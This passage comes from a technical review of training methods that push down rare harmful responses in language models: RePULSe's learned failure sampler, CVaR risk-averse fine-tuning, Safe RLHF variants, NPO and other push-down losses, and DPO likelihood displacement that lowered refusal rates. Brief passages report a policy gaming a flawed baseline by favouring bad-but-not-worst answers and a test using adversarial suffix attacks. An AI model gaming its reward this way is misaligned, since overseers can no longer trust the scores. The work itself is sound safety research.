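But this advantage is a constant factor, and the push on D still shrinks in proportion to D's probability. The table gives the approximate number of steps needed once only A and D remain and D has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The numbers are for exact averages and a step size of 1, with α = 0.1 for RePULSe.

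| Method | To halve D's probability | To cut it tenfold | To cut it a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 500 | 4,500 | 49,500 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 5 | 45 | 495 |
| RePULSe, λ = 2 | 4 | 12 | 23 |

CVaR training is almost as fast as RePULSe at first but falls far behind as D becomes rarer.

Real training is less favourable to CVaR than the comparison in the table, because a trainer who draws from the policy and keeps only the worst 1% discards 99 of every 100 responses. D still makes up only one in 10,000 of the generated responses. Lowering f makes the updates that include D larger and discards even more of the data.

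Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to language models with a simplified procedure. They generated one response to each prompt in a batch, kept those with the lowest returns, and updated the policy on these with PPO. Training started with the whole batch and gradually narrowed to the chosen fraction, because a policy that trains only on failures may never learn what a good response looks like. The settings they compared had final fractions between 20% and 40%.

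The experiments used GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively and to continue two sets of often toxic text without toxicity. On the prompts with the worst scores, risk-averse training raised the average non-toxicity score from ordinary RLHF's 1.69 to 2.06 on one toxicity task, and from 2.56 to 2.83 on the other. Both gains were several times larger than the variation between runs. The gain on film reviews, from −1.16 to −0.44, is less certain because the three runs varied widely. Risk-averse training also did better in a single run with the larger GPT-J. However, it left the policy slightly worse at predicting positive reviews.

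These scores describe typical answers to difficult prompts rather than rare answers to ordinary ones. The selection rule is also biased towards difficult prompts, because with one response per prompt, the lowest returns in a batch will mostly come from prompts that are already negative or toxic. The method may therefore work largely by training more on difficult prompts, which is useful but doesn't address a failure like D.

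### Risk-averse training in 2026

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and avoids sorting the responses. It uses an equivalent definition:

CVaR = the maximum over c of { c − (1/f) × average of max(c − r, 0) }

In the example with f = 1%, setting the cutoff c to 0 gives −100 × (0.001 × 4 + 0.0001 × 8) = −0.48, the same CVaR as before. A cutoff of −1 gives −1.37 and a cutoff of +1 gives −9.48, so c = 0 gives the highest of the three values.

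In this form, a small network can learn the cutoff for each prompt while the policy trains. The cutoff rises when less than a fraction f of the responses fall below it and drops when more do. The policy also takes f as an input, so a user can choose after training how cautious it should be. This added about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time.

The main experiments trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, with f at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The table shows results for a task in which the policy answers potentially harmful requests and a cost model scores the answers. Higher scores mean safer answers.

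| Policy | Mean score of worst 20% | Mean score of worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained on the fraction tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Adjustable policy | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Of the first four policies, one was untrained and the other three were trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, each using a fixed fraction. The comparison between the worst 90% and the worst 10% is the best evidence here that CVaR training works. Focusing on the worst 10% greatly improved the tail without harming the broader average. But the score measures only harm, so a policy that refused every request could do well on it. The adjustable policy's main benefit is convenience, since it roughly matches separately trained policies but does not surpass them.

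A third approach compares the policy's whole distribution of harm with the reference model's. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then limits the average harm. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks the policy's responses and the reference model's responses separately, from least to most harmful, and compares their harm at every rank. The policy must improve on the reference model by a set total across the ranks, and the developer can give the most harmful ranks extra weight.

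The total counts only the ranks that improve, so a policy could meet the requirement by making ordinary responses milder while its worst responses became more harmful. The paper proves that a weighted measure of risk improves by the full required amount only if no rank gets worse.

The paper's experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The cost model classified 55% of responses as safe before this training and 93% after Safe RLHF. The paper's method reached 97% with CVaR weights, but only 92% with equal weights and 88% with all the weight near a single rank. The paper's claim that its method consistently outperforms the baselines is therefore wrong for the last two versions, whose results also varied considerably across three training runs.

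CVaR weights had a smaller advantage on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, where GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts, lost on 25% and tied on the rest, and these rates varied by 7 or 8 percentage points between runs. It also scored lower than Safe RLHF on helpfulness. Two other weightings that emphasise harmful ranks more gradually had clearer leads, with win and loss rates of about 30% and 21% for one and 28% and 20% for the other.

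In all three papers, every training response comes from the policy, and the failures tested are fairly common. The smallest fraction in the Pythia experiments was 10%, and Chittepu and colleagues' best model still gave unsafe responses 3% of the time. The three papers' results support giving bad responses more weight when the policy already produces many of them.

### The RePULSe experiments

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with PPO, with REINFORCE using the leave-one-out baseline (RLOO), and with RLOO using the transformed reward. They also ran RePULSe with the policy as its own sampler. This last comparison is the most informative because it keeps the push-down term and removes only the learned sampler.

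RePULSe outperformed REINFORCE and PPO in the two-token experiment with DistilGPT2. But that version had no KL penalty, and the trained policy wrote phrases such as "member member" and "contributor contributor", which the toxicity classifier rated as harmless. The methods' average rewards were nearly equal, but they reflect only the classifier's score, not whether the text was still useful.

With a very strong KL penalty (10), the policy produced ordinary phrases such as "college professor". Over three runs at this setting, RePULSe was still less likely to produce swear words than the transformed reward, at a similar average return.

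The two larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts, a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary questions. They differed as follows:

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL penalty strength | 0.2 | 2 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |
| Test responses per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Computation per training run | about 2 GPU-hours | about 16 GPU-hours |

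For each method, Zhao and colleagues drew a curve through the settings that no other setting beat on both average return and failure rate. On Llama, RePULSe's curve was better than the baselines'. On SmolLM it was better only at low failure rates, so a developer who can accept a higher rate would gain nothing from the sampler.

Replacing the failure rate with CVaR, using the worst 0.01% of responses for SmolLM and the worst 0.3% for Llama, gave similar results. These fractions were chosen so that the responses would have rewards similar to those of failures, which suggests failure rates of very roughly 1 in 10,000 for SmolLM and 3 in 1,000 for Llama. At those rates, all the runs for one setting would together contain about 50 failures for SmolLM and 150 for Llama, which is enough to detect a halving of the failure rate but not a 10% difference.

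The Llama experiment uses a KL penalty of strength 2. At that strength, the best policy under the ordinary objective reduces the odds of a bad response, relative to one that scores 10 points higher, by a factor of only about 150. More training with PPO or plain RLOO can't lower the odds further. Part of RePULSe's advantage over these two methods could therefore come from its additional penalty rather than its sampler. Its advantage over using the policy as its own sampler is better evidence that the sampler helps.

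A developer has to give up little return to reduce failures below their rate at that optimum. Suppose a developer takes the best policy under the ordinary objective, deletes its failures and rescales the other probabilities. If the original policy fails with probability ε, the new policy's KL divergence from it is −log(1 − ε), or about ε when ε is small. The lost return is this divergence times the strength of the KL penalty. With a strength of 2 and a failure rate of 0.3% on every prompt, the loss is about 0.006 points, on a scale where rewards usually run from −10 to 10. A method that loses much more than this is probably also suppressing acceptable responses, or has not finished training.

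Policies trained with RePULSe also appeared more robust when Zhao and colleagues added adversarial suffixes to harmful prompts. Fewer attacks succeeded against them, with an attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 responses scored below the failure threshold. But the test used only ten prompts, so a different result on one prompt changes a model's attack success rate by ten percentage points. Repeated training runs reduce noise from training but do not make the ten prompts more representative.

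### The cost in policy updates

To account for the sampler's extra computation, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of generated responses. The baselines made four passes through the training prompts and RePULSe made two, so RePULSe's policy got half as many updates. When the baselines also made only two passes, RePULSe's lead was larger. The main comparison is therefore fair in terms of computation, and if anything understates how much the sampler helps per update.

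But the equal-computation result depends on the baselines having little to gain from more training. In both larger experiments, training the baselines for four passes instead of two improved their curves only modestly. Zhao and colleagues had chosen fairly strong KL penalties so that training would nearly converge on their limited hardware.

When Zhao and colleagues used weaker penalties, training took longer to converge and the extra updates helped more. RePULSe could still beat baselines that also made two passes, but it did much worse than those that made four. They expect it to catch up if every method trains close to convergence, as it did in the two-token experiment with no KL penalty, but this is still a prediction for larger models.

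A developer should therefore first check whether further ordinary training still helps. If it does, spending the computation on the policy instead of a sampler is likely to give a better result. The sampler becomes worth considering once the return and the failure rate have both levelled off.

In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the penalty weight α during training in the two-token setting with a strong KL penalty, and found that the final behaviour depended almost entirely on α's final value. A developer might therefore save compute by starting with ordinary reinforcement learning and adding the sampler only near the end. However, a sampler copied from a well-trained policy would rarely produce a failure to learn from. Starting the sampler from the reference model, which fails more often, could help, but Zhao and colleagues report no test of this.

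### Larger models, replications and DPO

Both language models in the larger experiments were small and gave short responses. A larger, better-trained model may fail too rarely for the sampler to learn much, and longer responses would make the importance weights far more uneven. A consistent error of 5% per token in the sampler's probabilities compounds to a factor of about 130 over 100 tokens and more than 10²¹ over 1,000. One response would then get practically all the weight, largely regardless of its reward.

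A more capable sampler is also a security risk, because RePULSe trains it to give harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues note that anyone could build a similar model by running ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reversed. The method therefore creates no new capability for misuse, but a developer who uses it has to store the sampler and protect it from theft or accidental release.

A limited search of preprints up to December 2026 found no independent replication of RePULSe, no test on a policy larger than Llama-3.2-1B and no direct comparison with DPO, including in the original experiments. Zhao and colleagues argue that DPO may not teach a model to avoid failures that are missing or scarce in the training data. That is plausible because the DPO loss doesn't determine the probability of absent responses, but it isn't evidence that RePULSe would outperform DPO with the same resources.

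A fair test of RePULSe against DPO would give both methods the same prompts, reward model and number of generated responses. Each method in the SmolLM experiment could generate about 400,000 responses, or 20 per prompt. A developer could build DPO pairs from that many responses, using any that scored below the failure threshold as the rejected ones. If the policy failed once in 10,000 responses, the dataset would contain about 40 failures. It is an open question whether DPO could learn as much from those 40 as RePULSe learns from its sampler.

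### How rare a failure has to be

With the same budget, 400,000 draws from the policy will contain about 400 examples of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses, and reweighting them may well be enough. If the failure occurs once in a million responses, the policy will probably not produce it in those draws, and the sampler can reach it only if milder failures lead towards it. A sampler therefore looks most useful for failures that the policy produces often enough to get the sampler started, but too rarely for reweighting the policy's own samples to keep reducing them.

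Studies that use a second model only to measure failure rates support the idea that it is more useful for rarer failures. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for failure probabilities around 1 in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports using, on average, more than 800 times less computation for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, including the computation used to train the second model. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first counts samples and the second counts computation, but the trend makes sense because direct sampling needs more samples as an event becomes rarer, while a trained sampler can keep producing it.

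Yang and colleagues had two advantages that RePULSe lacks. Their original model stayed fixed, so the sampler did not have to adapt to a changing policy. They also guided the sampler with a separate signal, which it could learn from before it first produced the event. The 800-fold figure is for events defined by whether particular tokens appear in the output, and such a signal is easier to construct for these events than for harmful advice in general. Their models were GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 2.6B, so this evidence does not cover frontier-scale models either.

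The weighted ensemble sampling of Liu and colleagues could be a compromise between ordinary sampling and a separate sampler, because it needs no second model. At each pause in generation, it groups the partial responses by the policy's internal activations and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose again that A and B begin with "I", while C and D begin with "Sure", and that the policy samples "Sure" 0.11% of the time. With 1,024 partial responses, about two thirds of batches will contain at least one that begins with "Sure". If the method then gives the "Sure" group half of the continuations, about 46 of the finished responses will be D. Ordinary sampling would produce D about once in ten batches.

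The method can only copy openings that the policy has already produced, so it would help little with failures whose first word has a one-in-a-million probability. It also depends on the activations separating dangerous openings from harmless ones. Liu and colleagues used it only to estimate failure rates, but a trainer could apply the push-down term to the same weighted responses.

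## Choosing the loss that lowers a response's probability

Most losses that penalise a response y update the model in the same direction, against ∇ log p(y), but they differ in the factor that multiplies this gradient. Some keep the factor constant, and others shrink it as the response becomes rarer. Training has little effect on rare failures if the factor shrinks too early, and can severely damage the model if it never shrinks.

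### Four losses and their factors

The simplest option is to minimise log p(y), which gives a factor of 1 at every probability. Zhao and colleagues use this loss in RePULSe. The method is known as *gradient ascent* because it increases −log p(y), the loss that ordinary fine-tuning minimises.

*Unlikelihood*, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimises −log(1 − p) for each token of the penalised response, where p is the token's probability. Since ∇p = p · ∇ log p, the gradient ∇p/(1 − p) equals ∇ log p multiplied by p/(1 − p). This factor is 1 for a token with probability 0.5 and about 0.0001 for a token with probability 0.0001.

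*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) is DPO without the chosen response. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed it for unlearning, which means making a model forget part of its training data. The loss for one penalised response is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p(y)/p_ref(y))^β)

and the factor is

2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

NPO's factor equals 1 while the policy matches the reference model, and falls towards 0 as the response becomes much less likely than under the reference model. DPO's factor falls similarly, but as the gap between the two responses in a pair grows. A smaller β delays the fall in NPO's factor, and as β approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

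*Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, also works without pairs, and needs only a label for each response, desirable or undesirable. For an undesirable response it minimises

s = σ(β · [log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) − z₀])

where z₀ is an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. The gradient treats z₀ as a constant, so the factor is β · s · (1 − s), times a weight that the developer sets.

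The table gives each factor for a failure whose initial probability is 0.0001, with z₀ set to 0 and KTO's weight set to 1. For the unlikelihood loss, the failure is a single token.

| Loss | Factor on ∇ log p | At the start | After a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | p/(1 − p) | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 2p^β/(p^β + p_ref^β) | 1 | 0.89 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 2p^β/(p^β + p_ref^β) | 1 | 0.18 |
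| KTO, β = 0.1 | β·s·(1 − s) | 0.025 | 0.0247 |
| KTO, β = 1 | β·s·(1 − s) | 0.25 | 0.083 |

The shape of KTO's factor matters more than its low starting value, which a developer can offset by raising the weight. The factor is largest when log(p/p_ref) equals z₀ and shrinks on both sides. At β = 1, if a failure has become 100 times more likely than it was under the reference model, KTO's factor falls to 4% of its starting value, while NPO's doubles. KTO's factor for a failure also changes when the probabilities of other responses change, because z₀ estimates the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. If that divergence has reached 5, the factor for a failure that is exactly as likely as before is 3% of its starting value at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.1.

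### Fading with probability, or fading with progress

The factor in the unlikelihood loss depends on the failure's current probability, while the factor in NPO depends on how far that probability has fallen since training began. NPO therefore starts at full strength even if the failure has a probability of one in a billion.

To see how much this matters, suppose that only A, the good response, and D, the dangerous one, remain, with D at 1 in 10,000. A perfect sampler supplies D at every step, so the developer no longer has to wait for it. These are the approximate numbers of steps needed with a step size of 0.1, leaving out the reward term and treating each response as one token:

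| Loss | To cut D's probability tenfold | To cut it a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 12 | 23 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 12 | 26 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 28 | 260 |
| Unlikelihood | 450,000 | 5 million |

If D's starting probability were one in a billion, the first three rows would stay the same and the figure in the last would be 100,000 times larger. With the same step size of 0.1, ordinary reinforcement learning would need about 45,000 steps for the first tenfold cut. A developer who paired a perfect sampler with unlikelihood would therefore get a push ten times weaker than the one the sampler was supposed to strengthen.

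In practice, training applies unlikelihood token by token. Suppose again that C and D both begin with "Sure", which the policy chooses 0.11% of the time, and that after "Sure" it gives D one time in eleven. When training penalises D, the factor is 0.0011 on the first word and about 0.1 on what follows. The push is much stronger than with the factor of 0.0001 for D as a whole, but nearly all of it shifts probability from D to C after "Sure", and hardly any makes "Sure" itself less likely.

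Unlikelihood also penalises the most predictable tokens most strongly. Under softmax, a penalised token with probability p has its own logit lowered by the step size times 1 − p with gradient ascent, and by the step size times p with unlikelihood. For a token with probability 0.99, such as the second half of a common word, these factors are 0.01 and 0.99. Zhao and colleagues chose gradient ascent because they expected unlikelihood to have little effect on rare failures. They thought unlikelihood might speed up early training, but left the comparison to future work.

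With NPO, the choice of β depends on how large a reduction the developer wants. Reducing D from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion is a 100,000-fold cut, after which NPO's factor would be 0.48 at β = 0.1 but only 0.00002 at β = 1. Replacing the reference model with the current policy partway through would restore the factor to 1 but lose the original anchor.

Even under gradient ascent, the push on a response can shrink as its absolute probability falls, if the developer weights the examples that way. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply gradient ascent to verified failures written by another model. They multiply each failure y by p(y)/q(y), where p is the probability under the model being trained and q is the probability under the model that wrote it. Because y appears in the data with probability q(y), the average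 push on it is proportional to p(y), as in ordinary reinforcement learning. This weighting suits their aim of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, where mistakes the model would never make matter little. They also clip the weights, with a lower limit that keeps some push on rare failures. RePULSe uses the same ratio but multiplies it by e^(−λr), which makes up for the rarity of the worst responses.

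### How gradient ascent destroys a model

A constant factor is dangerous because log p(y) has no minimum, so gradient ascent on a fixed set of responses can keep lowering it indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues documented the result in 2024 on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They took a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned all 200 biographies and tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. *Model utility* measured what the model could still do. *Forget quality* was the p-value of a test comparing the model with one never trained on the forgotten authors. They counted values above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

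Gradient ascent briefly improved forget quality, then ruined both scores as the model began to produce gibberish. Its forget quality peaked at the sixth training step on the 1% task and never reached 0.05 on the other two. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the peak came, which makes it hard to stop training there. Adding a *retain loss*, which is ordinary training on the authors the model should remember, did not prevent the collapse.

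On the 5% task, only versions of NPO exceeded 0.05; KTO did not, with or without a retain loss. On the 10% task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that exceeded 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility. With a heavier retain loss, NPO could even make the model forget 50% or 90% of the authors. On the 10% task, increasing the retain loss's weight up to about 2 improved forgetting as well as utility. The paper suggests that the retain loss preserved the general form of an answer while NPO removed the facts.

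They attribute the collapse to gradient ascent's constant push. Even when a response is already rare, each step lowers its logit by almost the full step size, so the parameters keep moving at the same speed. For a simple logistic model, they proved that the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. This protection also means that NPO takes longer to make a rare response rarer. For D at β = 1, each further tenfold cut in probability takes roughly ten times as many steps as the last.

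TOFU is an imperfect guide to rare failures because the model had just learned the answers it was supposed to forget, so they were likely from the start. NPO's advantage of starting at full strength matters least when the responses are already likely.

NPO also slows the damage but doesn't prevent it. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) ran NPO for ten epochs on the 5% task, and utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. They blamed penalising whole answers, and had GPT-4 pick out the words that carried the unwanted facts. Penalising only those words still reduced the model's utility by 74%, because the model also got worse at predicting the ordinary words, which weren't penalised directly. Training the model normally on the ordinary words slowed the decline considerably.

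The best results came from also replacing NPO's probabilities with raw logits. A token's probability can fall because training raises the logits of other tokens, which disturbs the whole distribution, whereas the logit-based loss lowers only the unwanted token's logit. The combined method matched NPO's forget quality and kept much more of the model's utility. For a developer penalising harmful answers, this suggests that training needs something to keep acceptable text likely, in addition to a gentler factor.

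### Why RePULSe can use gradient ascent

The usual KL penalty would not stop gradient ascent on a fixed D, however strong the penalty was. Removing a response completely adds only −log(1 − p_ref(y)) to KL(p ‖ p_ref), which is about 0.0001 for D.

RePULSe limits how far it lowers a response's probability by changing which responses it penalises. As a response becomes rare, it eventually drops out of the reward-weighted target and others replace it. NPO instead shrinks the gradient from each example. RePULSe's reward term also keeps raising the probability of good responses, much as the retain loss does in unlearning.

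This protection has limits. RePULSe always penalises some response at full strength, even when every sample is acceptable, and Zhao and colleagues mention that a poorly chosen penalty weight α early in training can produce degenerate policies. If a developer stores the sampler's failures and trains on them repeatedly, as with a DPO dataset, the protection disappears, and NPO with a small β would be safer.

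### A baseline that rewarded bad answers

Zhao and colleagues first tried a different loss. They drew low-reward samples from the target and applied ordinary REINFORCE to them, with the samples' own mean reward as the baseline:

average over y drawn from the target of (r(y) − mean reward under the target) · ∇ log p(y)

REINFORCE with a baseline works well on the policy's own samples. But when nearly every sample is bad, the mean reward is so low that any response slightly better than the mean counts as a success. The policy quickly learned to give responses that were bad but not the worst.

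The four-response example shows how this happens. At λ = 2 the target is 99.7% D, and its mean reward is about −7.99. C, with a reward of −4, is therefore well above average. With a step size of 1, the logits change as follows:

| Response | Reward | Share of the target | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0.002% | +0.0002 |
| B | 0 | 0.01% | +0.0009 |
| C | −4 | 0.3% | +0.0133 |
| D | −8 | 99.7% | −0.0144 |

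The update lowers D's probability, but it raises C's about 70 times as much as A's. A is a far better response than C, but it gets very little of the increase because it almost never appears among the samples.

Raising the baseline b fixes this. Zhao and colleagues show that it has the same effect as adding a gradient ascent term weighted by b minus the target's mean reward. If b is the policy's mean reward of 1.795, C's logit falls by about 0.01 instead of rising. In preliminary tests, raising the baseline performed about as well as plain gradient ascent, so they kept gradient ascent, which is simpler.

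Using the policy's mean reward as the baseline may still help when all the sampler's responses to a prompt are acceptable. Their rewards will be close to the mean, so the loss will lower their probability only weakly, whereas plain gradient ascent would penalise them at full strength. Zhao and colleagues expected little benefit from the baseline because the target gives good responses low weights, but it does so only if a worse response is among the same few samples.

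### Training only on wrong answers

Research on reasoning offers a kinder test of push-down losses, because the failures are common and a program can check them. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem in each batch. One version learned only from correct attempts and another only from wrong ones. They then measured how often the model solved a test problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded:

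| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| PPO, using both | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with correct attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Penalising wrong answers alone improved the model nearly as much as PPO did, and the model could still find unusual solutions. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, it solved 53.3% of problems within 256 attempts, up from 46.7% before training. The competition has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of two.

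Unlike gradient ascent on TOFU, the training did not collapse, even though it had no KL penalty. One likely reason is that each batch contained fresh attempts, so training stopped penalising a mistake once the policy stopped making it. Performance still declined noticeably after hundreds of steps on wrong attempts alone, but not in the version that gave correct attempts a tenth of the weight.

Zhu and colleagues analyse a different loss from the one they train with. Their analysis takes the loss to be the token's probability p, which gives a factor of p and would act as weakly on rare tokens as unlikelihood does. Their training used p/p_old, where p_old is the token's probability when the policy generated the attempt. This factor is 1 for a fresh sample, however rare the token, and drops to zero once the token's probability has fallen by 20%. It starts at 1 again in the next batch. Their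 results therefore support short bursts of something close to gradient ascent, rather than a loss whose effect fades as the token's absolute probability falls.

They also had to turn off the usual reward normalisation. Every wrong attempt has a reward of −1, so subtracting the mean from a batch of wrong attempts leaves zero and the model learns nothing. Zhao and colleagues' failed variant had the same fault of comparing bad responses only with one another.

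A wrong attempt can also contain a lot of good reasoning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers. The resulting model beat the standard instruction-tuned model by about 32% on the AIME 2024 problems, and came within 5% to 10% of a model trained on the same number of correct solutions. A loss that penalises every token of a failed attempt therefore lowers the probability of some steps worth learning.

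However, training on good answers is not a full substitute. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found on multiple-choice questions that training on correct answers did little to lower the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers did lower it, and near misses had the most influence. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) goes further by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. RePULSe's sampler is also trained to produce bad responses for another model to learn from, but it targets low-reward responses that the policy could still give rather than convincing mistakes.

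### Combining the push with other terms

Most preference and reward training raises the probability of some responses while lowering that of others. Experiments that use only a probability-lowering loss may not predict its effect in this combined training. Wang, Wang and colleagues studied the combined case in the 2026 version of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They recorded each final model's answers to held-out prompts, then calculated at earlier checkpoints whether each part of the loss was moving the model towards those answers or away from them.

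Under NPO alone, the push-down steadily moved the model towards its final answers, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a model can improve without any good examples to copy. Under DPO, the chosen responses produced most of this movement on prompts like those in the training data. On related prompts from another dataset, DPO's push-down first moved the model away from its final answers and later became the part that moved it towards them.

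Although the push-down worked against the final answers, the win rate fell when Wang and colleagues removed it from the early part of DPO training, so it was probably restraining the other term. In PPO and a related method, GRPO, the push-down opposed the final answers throughout training. They interpret this as a sign that it keeps the policy exploring, but acknowledge that their measurement cannot show whether this exploration leads to better answers.

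They then varied how strongly the loss lowered a response's probability during training. For DPO, they started with the chosen responses alone and shifted gradually to the rejected ones alone. For PPO and GRPO, they tried constant, periodic and adaptive changes. The adjusted methods scored higher than the originals on preference, reasoning and tool-use tests, averaged over three runs. These scores measure typical answers. The final answers in the analysis are also typical, since the model always took the most probable token. A schedule that improves typical answers could still leave D unchanged.

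## Detecting and preventing the suppression of good responses

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can keep falling while both become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability lost by the chosen response moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

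### Preferring "No" to "Never" and getting "Yes"

Likelihood displacement can't happen in the four-response example, where every response has its own logit and a DPO step always makes the chosen response more likely. In a real network the responses share parameters, and displacement can occur even in very simple cases.

Razin and colleagues used statements as prompts, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned the model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

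| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Fall in the chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% to 27% | other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | No in other spellings, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | Sure in other spellings, Maybe, No, Never |

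When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the displacement was harmless because probability moved from "Yes" to equivalents such as "yes". When they had similar meanings, probability often moved to the opposite answer. Other researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, training with many examples or long responses, or the initial fine-tuning. But displacement occurred in these tests with only one training example and one-token responses, and it also occurred without the initial fine-tuning.

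This follows from how a model calculates its logits. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding*, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list. A token's logit is the dot product of the two lists. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding along the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list, which raises the logit of any token whose list has a positive dot product with that difference.

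Suppose that "No" and "Never" differ only in how strongly they express denial, with a score of 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves the hidden embedding away from denial. With a step of size 1, the logit of "No" falls by 1, that of "Never" falls by 2 and that of "Yes" rises by 1. If their probabilities started at 85%, 5% and 10%, they end at 53%, 1% and 46%. The loss has fallen, because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never" instead of 17 times, but the model has become far more likely to answer "Yes".

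Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token answers. The larger the dot product between the lists of numbers for the chosen and rejected tokens, the more probability the chosen token loses (or the less it gains). The change also depends on a second term, which covers the other tokens and gives more weight to the likely ones. When the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, what they have in common cancels out of the update. Only their difference remains, and it can point towards something unrelated or opposite.

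### Finding the pairs that cause displacement

In longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every token matter too. Razin and colleagues combine them into the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. The length-normalised version averages the hidden embeddings over each response, giving one list h_w for the chosen response and one list h_l for the rejected one:

CHES = h_w · h_l − h_w · h_w

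A higher score means a more similar pair. If h_w is (3, 1), a rejected response with h_l = (3, 0) scores 9 − 10 = −1, while one with h_l = (0, 3) scores 3 − 10 = −7. The original version uses sums instead of averages, so it tends to score pairs with a long rejected response higher.

The original CHES score was tested on UltraFeedback. The pairs were ranked by score, and DPO was run separately on groups of 512 taken from five points in the ranking. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement. Calculating CHES requires a single pass of the model over the dataset, so it needs little compute compared with training.

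### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The clearest evidence that displacement can be dangerous comes from an experiment meant only to make models refuse harmful requests. Razin and colleagues took two models with some prior safety training and sampled two responses from each to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. They used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not, ranked refusals above other responses, and broke ties with a reward model.

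After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals. DPO was therefore mostly training the model to prefer one refusal to another, much as the small models had learned to prefer "No" to "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of harmful answers.

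They then tried three remedies:

- **Filtering.** They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the rate fell again.
- **A supervised term.** They kept all the pairs and added ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses to the loss. This also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.
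- **Better pairs.** They used responses from a varied set of models, labelled by people. The chosen responses became more likely, and the refusal rate did not drop.

Filtering discarded at least 85% of the data. That was a small loss here, because pairs with two responses of the same kind tended to have the highest scores, and a model could learn little about refusing from them. A developer with a reliable refusal judge could probably get much of the benefit by dropping every pair whose responses have the same label.

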